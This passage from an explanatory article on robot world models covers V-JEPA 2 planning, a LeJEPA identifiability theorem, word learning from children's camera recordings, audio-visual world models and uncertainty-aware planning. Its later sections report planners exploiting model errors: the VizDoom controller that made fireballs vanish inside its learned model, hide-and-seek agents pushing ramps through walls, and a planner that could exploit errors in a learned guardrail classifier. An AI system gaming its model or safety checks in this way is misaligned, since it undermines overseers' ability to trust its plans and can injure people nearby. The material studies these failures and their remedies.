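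They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a tabletop robot arm that people operated remotely. The video included failed attempts, and the researchers did not give the model labels for the task or for whether an attempt succeeded. Each frame came with seven numbers describing the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and an action was the change in these numbers from one frame to the next. The predictor learned to estimate the encoding of the next frame from the earlier frames and actions. Part of the training also fed its own prediction back in for a second step, to reduce the build-up of errors in rollouts.

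To give the robot a task, someone shows it a picture of the desired result. The planner encodes this goal image as $z_g$ and searches for the actions whose predicted encoding comes closest to it:

$$a^*_{1:T} = \arg\min_{a_{1:T}} \; \|\hat{z}_T(a_{1:T}) - z_g\|_1$$

In the reported timing comparison, each plan covered only one action. The planner sampled 800 candidate actions, refined the best of them over 10 rounds, executed the resulting action and took a new observation. In one test, the movement the model scored best had the right direction but about half the right length, an error that frequent replanning can correct.

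Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded behaviour, after training Octo further on the full set of robot recordings. The table shows the percentage of successful trials, out of ten per task in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
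| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up and place a box | 10 | 65 |

These are good results for a model trained without data from either laboratory, but 20 trials per task give only rough percentages. The tasks also aren't directly comparable. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it in a separate test, even though placing the box requires grasping it. In the pick-and-place tasks, people gave the planner two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, so the planner didn't have to work out that it should pick the object up first.

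Predicting encodings also took much less computation than generating video. In one of the laboratories, Assran and colleagues ran the same kind of planner on Cosmos, a video generator they had adapted to the robot. Planning each action took 4 minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC, even though the planner considered only a tenth as many candidates with Cosmos. The robot never completed a pick-and-place task using Cosmos.

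V-JEPA 2-AC has weaknesses that would matter outside a laboratory. It has to infer from the camera image which way "left" is for the robot, and it makes mistakes when the robot's base is out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. Predicting what people will do is even harder. On cooking videos from 45 kitchens, a classifier that used V-JEPA 2's encodings predicted what the person would do one second later. Its top five guesses included the right action about 40 per cent of the time, averaged over types of action. The previous best was 28 per cent, but a robot working next to a toddler would need much more accurate predictions.

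Two later models train the encoder differently. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) applies the loss to visible patches as well as hidden ones, to make the encodings informative about each part of the picture. That might help with small objects such as a knife on a counter. LeVJEPA drops the slow copy and the predictor, and relies on SIGReg to prevent collapse. Kuhn and colleagues report that it matches or beats V-JEPA 2 with 5.6 to 20.8 times less computation when both train on the same data. Those comparisons tested the encodings on classification, and used smaller encoders and much less video than the original V-JEPA 2. LeVJEPA learns by matching different crops of the same moments, so a planner would still need a separately trained predictor of the effects of actions.

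### When an encoding matches the world

Even an encoding that has not collapsed may mix up the things a planner needs to keep apart. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, ask when it corresponds to the real state of the world. They assume that the world has $N$ hidden variables $w$, such as the angle of a tap and the position of a cup. An unknown process $g$ turns these into a picture, and the encoder $f$ turns the picture into an encoding $z = f(g(w))$. Their theorem states that, in a certain class of worlds, LeJEPA's loss is lowest exactly when

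$$z = Qw$$

where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The encoding then contains every hidden variable without distortion, but its axes may point in different directions from the real ones.

The assumptions about the hidden variables are strict. They have to be independent of each other, and each has to change independently of the others. Their overall distribution must stay the same over time, and it must be normal. From one moment to the next, they must follow

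$$w' = \rho w + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is fresh normal noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the same for every variable. The encoding needs as many dimensions as there are hidden variables. The picture also has to contain enough information to recover them all, which rules out a toddler behind a table.

The proof relies on the fact that, in such a world, distorted features are harder to predict than undistorted ones. LeJEPA favours encodings that change little from one moment to the next while keeping a fixed spread. This amounts to making each coordinate at one moment correlate as strongly as possible with the same coordinate at the next. Any coordinate is a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, which mathematicians write with Hermite polynomials. The part of degree $d$ has a correlation of exactly $\rho^d$ between the two moments. If $p_d$ is the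 share of the coordinate's variance that comes from degree $d$, its total correlation is

$$p_1\rho + p_2\rho^2 + p_3\rho^3 + \dots \le \rho$$

The two sides are equal only if the coordinate is entirely linear. If $\rho = 0.9$, a linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9, and one that is 80 per cent linear and 20 per cent quadratic has 0.882. Since any curvature lowers the correlation, the best encoder is linear. The cloud must also be round, so the encoder cannot stretch or merge the variables and can only rotate or reflect them.

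Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. If the hidden variables change independently, with stable statistics and additive noise, the normal distribution is the only one for which every best encoder is linear. They checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, assuming some standard background results.

A kitchen isn't such a world, because a hob is on or off, and a toddler's position is not independent of the position of the cup she is carrying. Klindt and colleagues suggest that the variables a task depends on are often sums of many small influences, and therefore roughly normal, but they acknowledge that this is an argument rather than evidence. Das and Chaudhari's finding also counts somewhat against their suggestion. In the theorem's world, one encoder can satisfy both of LeJEPA's terms perfectly, so a conflict between them on real images may be a sign that those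 images come from a different kind of world.

The theorem also covers imperfect training. If the prediction loss is $\delta$ above its minimum and the cloud has exactly the right spread, the total squared error of the encoding is at most $D + D^2$, where $D = \delta/(2\rho(1-\rho))$. For $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is about 0.06 when $\rho$ is 0.9 but about 0.76 when $\rho$ is 0.99. The guarantee is therefore much weaker when successive video frames are nearly identical, unless training brings the loss very close to its minimum.

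### A simulated arm and a repainted background

Klindt and colleagues tested the theorem on camera images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a normal distribution, as the theorem requires, the true angles explained about 95 per cent of the variation in the encoding (an R² of 0.95). On recordings from 10,000 episodes in which a trained agent moved the arm towards targets, the R² never exceeded 0.5. It was below zero for frames close together in time, meaning the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

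How well a linear readout recovers the joint angles matters more to someone who wants to use the encoding. At the best spacing between frames, its R² was 0.80 for one joint and 0.78 for the other. With adjacent frames, it was 0.71 for the first joint and about zero for the second, so the readout would have missed half of the arm's state.

The theorem needs a normal distribution, and in separate simulations recovery was worse for uniform variables, although Tech Times describes the successful condition as roughly uniform exploration. The test also doesn't show that pursuing goals was itself the problem, because the recordings broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once, including the one that both joints change at the same rate. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data with something close to a random walk. This is easy in a simulator, but a real arm moving this way in a kitchen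 would be as likely to swing towards the toddler as away from her.

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models cope with changes in appearance on Push-T, a task in which a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. The models included *LeWorldModel* (2026), which applies LeJEPA's recipe to video with actions; PLDM, another JEPA; and DINO-WM, which trains a predictor on top of a frozen image encoder. The table shows the percentage of successful plans after a single change to the scene.

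| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Agent's colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Background colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Agent's shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Block's shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |

The baselines depend heavily on the set-up, and in a separate comparison by the same researchers, LeWorldModel succeeded 94 per cent of the time. The drops within the table are still striking, because repainting the background doesn't change how the block moves.

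Maes and colleagues also compared the prediction errors of successful and failed plans, using 256 trajectories in each of four settings. The errors overlapped so much that they were a poor guide to whether a plan would work.

### LeCun's guardrail costs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop models of this kind. According to Tech Times, the company raised 1.03 billion dollars in March 2026, at a valuation of 3.5 billion before the investment, and plans to start with healthcare, robotics and industrial automation. Mistakes in these fields can injure people, so it matters whether LeCun is right about how to make such agents safe.

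He argues that safety can be part of the planner's objective. The agent chooses actions only by minimizing a cost over predicted states, so engineers can add guardrail costs that rise whenever a plan would break a rule. His 2022 paper includes a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" that the agent cannot change by learning, and in later talks he has called the general approach objective-driven AI. Added to V-JEPA 2-AC's planner, guardrails would give

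$$a^*_{1:T} = \arg\min_{a_{1:T}} \left[\|\hat{z}_T - z_g\|_1 + \sum_{k=1}^{T}\sum_j \lambda_j\, G_j(\hat{z}_k)\right]$$

where $G_j$ is high if a predicted state breaks rule $j$, and $\lambda_j$ sets how much that counts.

The second term would fill a gap in V-JEPA 2-AC's cost function, which compares only the last predicted state with the goal image. A plan that carries a pan of boiling water over the toddler's head gets no extra penalty if she and the pan both end up where the image shows them. A guardrail would score every step, even in plans that no engineer had thought of. Engineers could also change a rule without retraining the world model.

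Each $G_j$ has to be a function of the predicted state, which makes some rules harder to write than others. Rules about the robot's own body are fairly easy, because V-JEPA 2-AC receives the gripper's position as separate, labelled numbers. Assran and colleagues already limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, though they did so because the training data contained few larger ones. A rule about the toddler is much harder to write, because V-JEPA 2 encodes each frame as 360,448 numbers and none of them is labelled as representing a toddler. The same problem arises more broadly in stating what is harmful in a model without labels.

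The theorem of Klindt and colleagues reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose the world has two hidden variables, the toddler's distance from the hob and the brightness of a lamp, and the encoder has rotated the axes by 45 degrees, so that each coordinate mixes the two equally. If a guardrail used the coordinate that subtracts brightness from distance, dimming the lamp would raise its reading as if the toddler had moved away from the hob. If the theorem's conditions held, her distance would be a fixed weighted sum of the coordinates. Engineers could find the weights with about as many accurately labelled examples as there are hidden variables, but they could not find them without any labels.

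Klindt and colleagues also prove that planning with the encoding is as good as planning with the real variables, but only for costs that stay the same under any rotation. A rule about the toddler's distance from the hob doesn't meet that condition. Goal images avoid the problem because the same encoder rotates the goal and the predicted state together, which leaves the distance between them unchanged. Guardrails could use pictures of forbidden situations in the same way, but the distance between two encodings reflects the whole scene. A picture of a toddler touching the hob could therefore be closer to a harmless frame of the same kitchen than to the same accident in another kitchen.

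Engineers could train LeCun's $G_j$ on labelled examples, like any other classifier, and this is probably the best available option. But the guardrail would then be another learned component, no longer hard-wired in the sense that made it attractive, and the planner could exploit its errors as well as the world model's. The classifier would also depend on encodings like those Maes and colleagues tested. If a new background colour can ruin a plan, it might also stop the classifier from recognizing the toddler.

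Training the classifier can't help if the information is missing from the encoding. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that V-JEPA 2-AC's abilities are limited by what its encoder represents. If the encoder omits the toddler's hand because the hand's movements are hard to predict, plans that differ only in whether they hurt that hand will get the same guardrail cost, however large engineers make $\lambda_j$.

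## A child's camera and microphone: learning from sight and sound together

Training a guardrail requires labelled examples. Recordings made at home contain some without any extra labelling, because people talk about what they are looking at. For example, a microphone near a toddler picks up "careful, that's hot" while the camera films the hob. Children learn from such sights and sounds, so recordings from cameras worn by infants are a good test of how much a machine could learn from them.

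One widely used collection, SAYCam, comes from three children who wore head cameras for about two hours a week, from roughly 6 to 32 months of age. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) puts the total at 478 hours. Early work such as *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) used only the video.

### Matching words to frames

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, added language to the video. They used 61 hours of recordings from one child, about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours between 6 and 25 months, and paired 600,000 video frames with 37,500 utterances. The model received the speech as typed transcripts rather than raw audio, so the boundaries between words were already marked and the intonation was lost.

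One network encodes a frame as a vector $v_i$, and another encodes the utterance that went with it as $u_i$. A contrastive loss of the usual kind, for a batch of $N$ pairs, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{v_i\cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_i\cdot u_j/\tau}} + \ln\frac{e^{v_i\cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_j\cdot u_i/\tau}}\right]$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates similar vectors. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right utterance for a frame, and the second is the probability of picking the right frame for an utterance. This loss also rules out the complete collapse that troubles JEPAs. If every frame and utterance had the same encoding, each fraction would be $1/N$, and with 256 pairs the loss would be $\ln 256$, or about 5.5, instead of zero.

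Vong and colleagues tested the model by asking it to match a word to one of four frames from the child's camera, so guessing would score 25 per cent. It chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time across 22 concepts. When they shuffled which words went with which frames before training, the score fell to 26.7 per cent, so the learning depended on words and sights occurring together. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7 per cent on the same test. The gap was much wider on clean photographs of 64 kinds of object, where the child's model scored 34.7 per cent and CLIP scored 99.4 per cent.

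Some of the model's errors would matter to anyone hoping to build a guardrail from words learned this way. The adults around this child mostly said "hand" when the child was playing with sand, and the model learned to match "hand" with pictures of sand. Vong and colleagues estimate that one directly labelled picture is worth at least seven examples from natural speech.

### More children, better eyes

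*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) extended the experiment to all three SAYCam children, with about seven times as much data, by using software to transcribe the speech. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that a model can also learn words in a single pass through the recordings in time order, as a child has to.

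BabyView is a newer and much larger dataset, whose 2026 release has 2,701 hours of video from 51 children, mostly filmed at home and often in well-off families. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on the 2,441 hours that were mainly in English, again using transcripts. Their best model matched words to photographs of 60 common objects with 81.6 per cent accuracy, but its visual encoder had already been trained on about 1.7 billion internet images. Models with encoders trained only on BabyView did far worse, even though their encodings could be used to sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly. The difficulty seems to be recognizing objects in a child's cluttered, moving view while somebody is talking about them.

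Most of the talk isn't about anything in view. Frank and colleagues used a commercial vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rate every pair of frame and utterance, and it classified only 10 per cent as referring to something visible. Comparison with human ratings suggested a true figure of about 16 per cent. Training only on the pairs Gemini selected raised the best model's accuracy to 88.8 per cent. A robot starting from scratch couldn't select its data this way, because the selection required a model that had already been trained on what the words meant.

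In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on an earlier, 863-hour release of BabyView, using no outside data to train the encoders. They tested the models on nouns, adjectives and simple grammar, with two options per question. The models scored 53.6 and 50.5 per cent, barely better than guessing. The contrastive model scored 66.5 per cent after training on a similar amount of captioned photographs, and 61.2 per cent when the researchers mismatched three quarters of the captions. Mismatched language is therefore probably only part of the problem with the child's recordings. Learning from both streams didn't make the separate vision and language encoders much better, and often made them worse.

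How close such models come to children's word knowledge depends on the child's age. Frank and colleagues could estimate children's scores from parents' reports for 40 of the 60 objects. The model with internet-trained vision does better than one-year-olds, who recognize few of these 40 names even though they have been awake for more hours than BabyView contains. Children improve very quickly in their second year, while the model's accuracy rises gradually as it gets more data. On a harder vocabulary test for children aged 5 to 12, the best model scored only 48 per cent, partly because many of the words never appeared in its training data.

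### Words without a transcript

Transcription does a good deal of a child's work in advance, since continuous speech has no reliable gaps between words. David Harwath and colleagues showed in 2018 that a model can find words in raw recordings if it also has pictures. They used photographs that people had described aloud. One network produces an encoding $I_{r,c}$ for each cell of a grid laid over the photograph, and another produces an encoding $A_t$ for each short stretch of sound. One way they scored the match between a photograph and a recording was

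$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{r,c}\; I_{r,c}\cdot A_t$$

The score takes the best-matching part of the picture for each moment of sound, then averages these matches over the recording. Training raises the score of true pairs of picture and recording above that of mismatched ones. After training, a high value of $I_{r,c}\cdot A_t$ indicates where an object is and when the speaker names it, without any text.

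Those speakers were deliberately describing the photographs, which makes the task much easier than learning from a parent's everyday talk. In 2022, Mitja Nikolaus and colleagues trained a model on something closer to ordinary talk, the dialogue of the cartoon *Peppa Pig*, whose characters often discuss things that are not on screen. The model learned some of the links between speech and picture, but cartoon images are still far simpler than views of a real kitchen.

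The same method works for other sounds. *A Survey on World Models Grounded in Acoustic Physical Information* (2025) describes models that learn which sounds and videos belong together. Engineers can then adapt these models to locate the source of a sound or separate overlapping sounds. This would help the kitchen robot link crying to a toddler in view, but not predict what will make her cry.

### Physics from a child's video

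Prediction is the subject of Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They trained a network $\Psi$ on 868 hours of BabyView video, without the sound. It receives one frame $f_1$ and a random tenth of the patches from a second frame $f_2$, filmed 0.15 to 0.45 seconds later, and has to fill in the rest:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|f_2 - \Psi(f_1, f_2^{\text{masked}})\|^2$$

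The first frame already shows what everything looks like, so the few visible patches of the second frame mainly add information about movement. If the researchers shift one of those patches after training, say a patch of a cup slightly to the left, the network redraws the whole cup further left and leaves the table where it was. The pixels that move together make up an object, so the researchers can find objects this way without anyone labeling them.

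Aw and colleagues tested physical prediction on short clips of a hand moving one or two objects, for example pulling away another object's support. The network came close to 100 per cent on almost every category. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks. The original V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video, also came close to 100 per cent, but a version the researchers trained on BabyView did not.

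This is an impressive use of little data, but the physics test is lenient. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the true second frame than the first frame is, so it only has to beat predicting that nothing moves. The network also gets to see where the hand ends up. The test does not cover object permanence, such as whether the network expects a toddler who has crawled behind a table to still be there. Aw and colleagues did not compare the network with children directly, and they say a proper comparison would need matched tests for both. They also acknowledge that the network gives blurry predictions when the outcome is uncertain, which is a serious limitation when a glass may or may not fall.

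The main problem for a planner is that edited patches are a poor substitute for actions. Suppose the robot needs to know what will happen if it pushes a glass. Somebody would have to put a patch of the glass into the second frame, and that patch already contains part of the answer. The network will draw a glass that slid if the patch shows the rim upright and a little to the left, or one that fell if it shows the rim lying on the table. A planner needs to predict which of these its own motor command will cause, so the training data needs action labels, as Dreamer 4's did.

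Even with action labels, infant recordings could mislead a model about causes, because adults protect the child. If a parent catches her wrist every time she reaches for the hob, the video never shows a burn.

### What a microphone adds

Sound can reveal things outside the camera's view, such as the toddler behind the table, and things that no camera could see. *Listen Before Act* (2026) mentions SonicSense, a system that infers what is inside a container from the vibrations when a robot handles it. Sound also helps with tasks that involve physical contact. In *MicCheck* (2025), a robot with a cheap microphone succeeded at picking up and pouring 80 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent using vision alone. It did less well at shaking bottle caps to sort them by whether they had a screw inside. It was right for 70 per cent of the caps with a screw and 60 per cent of those without,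 when guessing would get about half right.

In *Learning Robot Manipulation from Audio World Models*, Zhang and Gienger (2025) had a robot use sound to help it fill a bottle with water, a task in which the camera image hardly changes but the pitch rises. Their model takes about 1.3 seconds of sound and predicts the next 2.6 seconds. A separate policy then chooses the robot's movements from the camera image, the current sound and the predicted sound. The robot succeeded in all 30 trials, but they don't report a success rate for the same robot without the prediction.

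Their sound model doesn't take actions as input. Shortly before the bottle was full, it predicted the click of somebody releasing the dispenser's button, because it had learned what the human operators usually did at that pitch. The policy then released the button too. This is fine for imitation, but if a planner used the model to predict what would happen if it kept pressing, the model would predict that the button had been released and the bottle had not overflowed.

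Sound is difficult to line up with the other data at two very different time scales. The crack of a glass may last a few hundredths of a second, and *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (2026) points out that many robot policies commit to a chunk of several movements before taking in new input. A short sound in the middle of a chunk can be over before the policy processes it. The robot's motors are also noisy just when it touches things.

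With speech, the gap is more often seconds long, because a parent may say "ball" before the child turns to look at it. *Objects Before Words* (2026) tracks candidate objects through a short window around each utterance and lets training match the words to any of them. This improved accuracy on the SAYCam child's frames by 2.6 percentage points over the model of Vong and colleagues. A wider window can help only if the object comes into view during it. Frank and colleagues tried frames from up to five seconds before or after an utterance and also found only some gains.

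### Predicting both streams from an action

An audio-visual world model predicts what the agent will see and hear after a particular action. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Audio-Visual World Models*, built one using about 30 hours of recordings from 76 simulated indoor scenes. In each scene a ringtone plays from a fixed spot while the agent moves forward, turns or stops. Given recent pictures $o^v$ and two-ear sound $o^a$, the model predicts both after a movement $a$ that takes $\Delta$ time steps:

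$$p_\theta(o^v_{t+\Delta},\, o^a_{t+\Delta} \mid o^v_{t-m+1:t},\, o^a_{t-m+1:t},\, a_{t\to t+\Delta},\, \Delta)$$

They trained the visual part first, then the sound part with everything else frozen, and finally both together. Training both from the start made the sound predictions worse.

Good-sounding audio can still be wrong about the room, so Wang, Zheng and colleagues also checked the difference in loudness between the two ears:

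$$\text{ILD} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\text{RMS}_{\text{left}}}{\text{RMS}_{\text{right}}}$$

where RMS is the average strength of the signal. If the agent turns so that the ringtone is on its left, this number should go up. The model's predictions were off by about 2.5 decibels, compared with 3.0 for an existing audio-video generator that the researchers had adapted to take actions. They measured timing by finding the shift at which changes in loudness best match movement in the picture. The model's shift was wrong by about 1.2 frames, and the adapted generator's by 1.7.

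The model helped modestly with planning. Wang, Zheng and colleagues took an agent that could already walk towards a sound and let it compare short rollouts before each move. In one setting, the average number of actions fell from 333 to 317. With a perfect model, it would have been 298, so the learned model achieved a little under half of the possible reduction.

Larger generators now produce both video and sound. *Cosmos 3* (2026) presents a model that can generate the two together, or either one to fit the other. *EchoWM* (2026) describes generated scenes that a user can move through, with matching sound effects and speech. As with silent video generators, a convincing scene is weak evidence that the model correctly predicts the effects of actions.

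In the simulated homes, the agent's actions change only where it listens from. The phone rings whatever the agent does, and the agent can't break a glass or frighten a child. A kitchen robot would need training data in which its own actions cause sounds. With that data, its model could predict the crash of a glass before the robot knocked it over. It could also predict more accurately how much quieter the toddler's crying would get if the robot shut the pantry door. A planner that rewards low noise would then be more likely to shut the door.

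## The VizDoom agent that exploited its own model's errors

Shutting the pantry door would be a harmful plan based on a correct prediction. A planner can also do harm by choosing plans that work only inside its model. In a well-known example, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a video game. The agent found ways of moving that kept the copy's monsters from shooting at it, but no movement does this in the real game.

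### A game inside a predictor

VizDoom adapts the shooter Doom for AI research. In the scenario Ha and Schmidhuber chose, the agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from the far side of a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

The training data came from 10,000 games played at random. An image compressor with 4.4 million parameters learned to turn each frame into 64 numbers, $z_t$, from which it could redraw the frame. A recurrent network with 1.7 million parameters then learned to predict

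$$p(z_{t+1}, d_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, m_t)$$

where $m_t$ is the network's memory of the game so far and $d_{t+1}$ records whether the agent dies. The third part, the controller, was tiny. It multiplied the compressed frame and the memory by 1,088 adjustable weights to get an action:

$$a_t = W[z_t, m_t]$$

An evolutionary algorithm tested many versions of $W$ and moved towards those that survived longest. All the trials took place inside the predictor, which fed its own output back in as the next compressed frame. The controller didn't play the real game until it had finished training.

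### Fireballs that never formed

In early experiments, the controller moved in ways that sometimes kept the monsters from shooting for a whole rollout. If a fireball began to form, the agent's movements could make it vanish. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the predictor only approximated the game and couldn't even keep track of the number of monsters. The controller could also read the predictor's memory, much as if a player could see the game engine's internal state. The evolutionary search could therefore find movements that pushed the memory into states that produced no fireballs. Random play had probably produced few examples of such movements, so the predictor had little data to correct its errors.

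Ha and Schmidhuber made this harder by adding randomness. Their predictor outputs a mixture of several possible next states, each with a probability $w_k$. A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, changes these probabilities to

$$w_k' = \frac{w_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j^{1/\tau}}$$

and a higher temperature also spreads the samples more widely around each possibility. Suppose the predictor gives a 10 per cent chance that a monster shoots and a 90 per cent chance that it doesn't. At a temperature of 0.1, the chance of a shot falls to about 3 in 10 billion. At 1.15, it rises to about 13 per cent.

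They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game. The table gives average survival times, with standard deviations.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
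| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller survived nearly to the time limit in the model but did no better than random play in the real game. This result isn't quite a case of exploitation, because the monsters in that model failed to shoot no matter what the agent did, so the controller had no chance to learn to dodge.

A higher temperature helped partly because the model produced fireballs again. It also made exploits less reliable, since a precise sequence of moves that extinguishes a fireball is likely to fail when the next state is noisier. The fireballs' paths also became less predictable than in the real game, so a controller that could survive them had more skill than the real game required. At a temperature of 1.30, the model was so difficult that the controller learned less, though its results in the real game varied less than at 1.15.

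Anyone who saw only the middle column would have picked the worst controller. Ha and Schmidhuber identified 1.15 as the best setting by testing all five controllers in the real game, where dying harms no one. Testing a kitchen robot's controllers the same way could injure someone.

Agents can also exploit errors in handwritten simulators. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, including one about the VizDoom agent. In another, agents playing hide-and-seek in a physics simulator learned to push ramps through the walls so that their opponents couldn't use them. Engineers can at least look for the faulty rule in a handwritten simulator, whereas the VizDoom error was spread across 1.7 million learned parameters.

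### Why searching finds errors

The controller in VizDoom had many chances to influence its model, but choosing from a fixed list of plans is enough to produce the basic effect. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described it for business decisions. Suppose plan $i$ has a true value $\mu_i$ and an estimated value $V_i$ that is correct on average. If $i^*$ is the plan with the highest estimate and $j$ is the plan that is really best, then

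$$\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}] \ge \mathbb{E}[V_j] = \mu_j \ge \mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*}]$$

The first step holds because the chosen plan has the highest estimate, and the last holds because the chosen plan can't be better than the best one. So on average the chosen plan is worth no more than its estimate, and usually less, even though each plan's estimate is unbiased.

In an example from the paper, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three plans are equally good and the estimates of their value have errors of one unit. The value of the plan with the highest estimate is then overestimated by 0.85 units on average. The same calculation gives about 3.2 units for 1,000 plans and about 4.9 for a million. The overestimate is smaller when the plans' true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected some of their simulation results.

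In this example, the chosen plan is worth less than its estimate, but choosing it does no harm because all the plans are equally good. Harm becomes likely when the model is least accurate about the worst plans. Suppose one careful plan is worth 1, and the model estimates it with an error of only 0.1. The other 999 plans take the robot into situations it has never recorded. Each is worth −5, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 3. The highest of these 999 estimates will average about 4.7, so the planner will usually reject the careful plan.

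Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate with Bayesian methods before comparing them. If the agent expects plans to be worth $m$ on average, with a standard deviation of $s$, and the estimate has an error of $\sigma$, the adjusted value is

$$m + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2}(V - m)$$

With $m = 0$ and $s = 1$, the estimate of 4.7 shrinks to about 0.5, while the careful plan's estimate stays close to 1, so the planner now correctly chooses the careful plan. But it needs $\sigma$ for every plan, and a single neural network trained on recordings doesn't reliably provide that.

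### Ensembles, short rollouts and penalties

The usual substitute is to train several networks on the same task and see whether they agree. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced PETS, short for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling. Each network predicts a distribution over next states, to allow for randomness in the world, and differences between the networks indicate epistemic uncertainty. To score a plan, PETS simulates $P$ copies of the agent, known as particles, and averages their total rewards:

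$$\hat{J}(a_{t:t+H-1}) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{k=t}^{t+H-1} r(z_k^{(i)}, a_k), \qquad z_{k+1}^{(i)} \sim p_{\theta_{b(i)}}(\cdot \mid z_k^{(i)}, a_k)$$

Here $b(i)$ is the network that simulates particle $i$. In the version that *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses, each particle keeps the same randomly assigned network for the whole rollout, so it follows one consistent hypothesis about the world. A plan that exploits an error in one of five networks will do badly for most particles. Chua and colleagues report that PETS matched the final performance of model-free methods on several simulated tasks. On one task, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than one leading method and 125 times fewer than another.

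Averaging reduces the influence of one network's error, but a plan can still be chosen because a few particles score extremely well. The average also doesn't account for disagreement between the networks.

Another remedy is to stop each rollout before its errors build up. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, presented model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which starts short rollouts from states the agent really visited. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes this as

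$$s_0 \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{real}}, \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} \sim \hat{p}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

for a small number of steps. Cutting the earlier 50-step rollout to 5 steps would reduce its chance of a serious mistake from about 40 per cent to about 5. Janner and colleagues first derived a worst-case guarantee, but it implied that an agent should always prefer real data to the model's. They could justify using the model only after measuring how well it predicted the behaviour of new policies.

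Short rollouts miss slow dangers, such as a pan that boils dry after ten minutes. The agent must rely on a learned value for everything after the last step, and that value can be wrong too. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on MBPO by adapting rollouts to how reliable the model seems, which again requires measuring uncertainty.

*MOPO* (2020) uses uncertainty directly, in agents that learn from recordings and can't collect more data. It subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward $\hat{r}$ at each step:

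$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a)$$

The uncertainty $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. If $u$ is never smaller than the effect of the model's real error, and $\lambda$ is set accordingly, the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi \left[J(\pi) - 2\lambda\, U(\pi)\right]$$

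where $J$ is a policy's true expected reward and $U$ is the total uncertainty expected along its rollouts. In other words, the agent does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is reliable.

The guarantee depends on a quantity that nobody can compute without knowing the true dynamics. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that practical versions replace this quantity with rules of thumb based on ensembles. A network's predicted standard deviation also includes randomness that the network models accurately, so the agent may avoid a harmless but unpredictable action. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the recordings contain expert behavior.

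### When every network makes the same mistake

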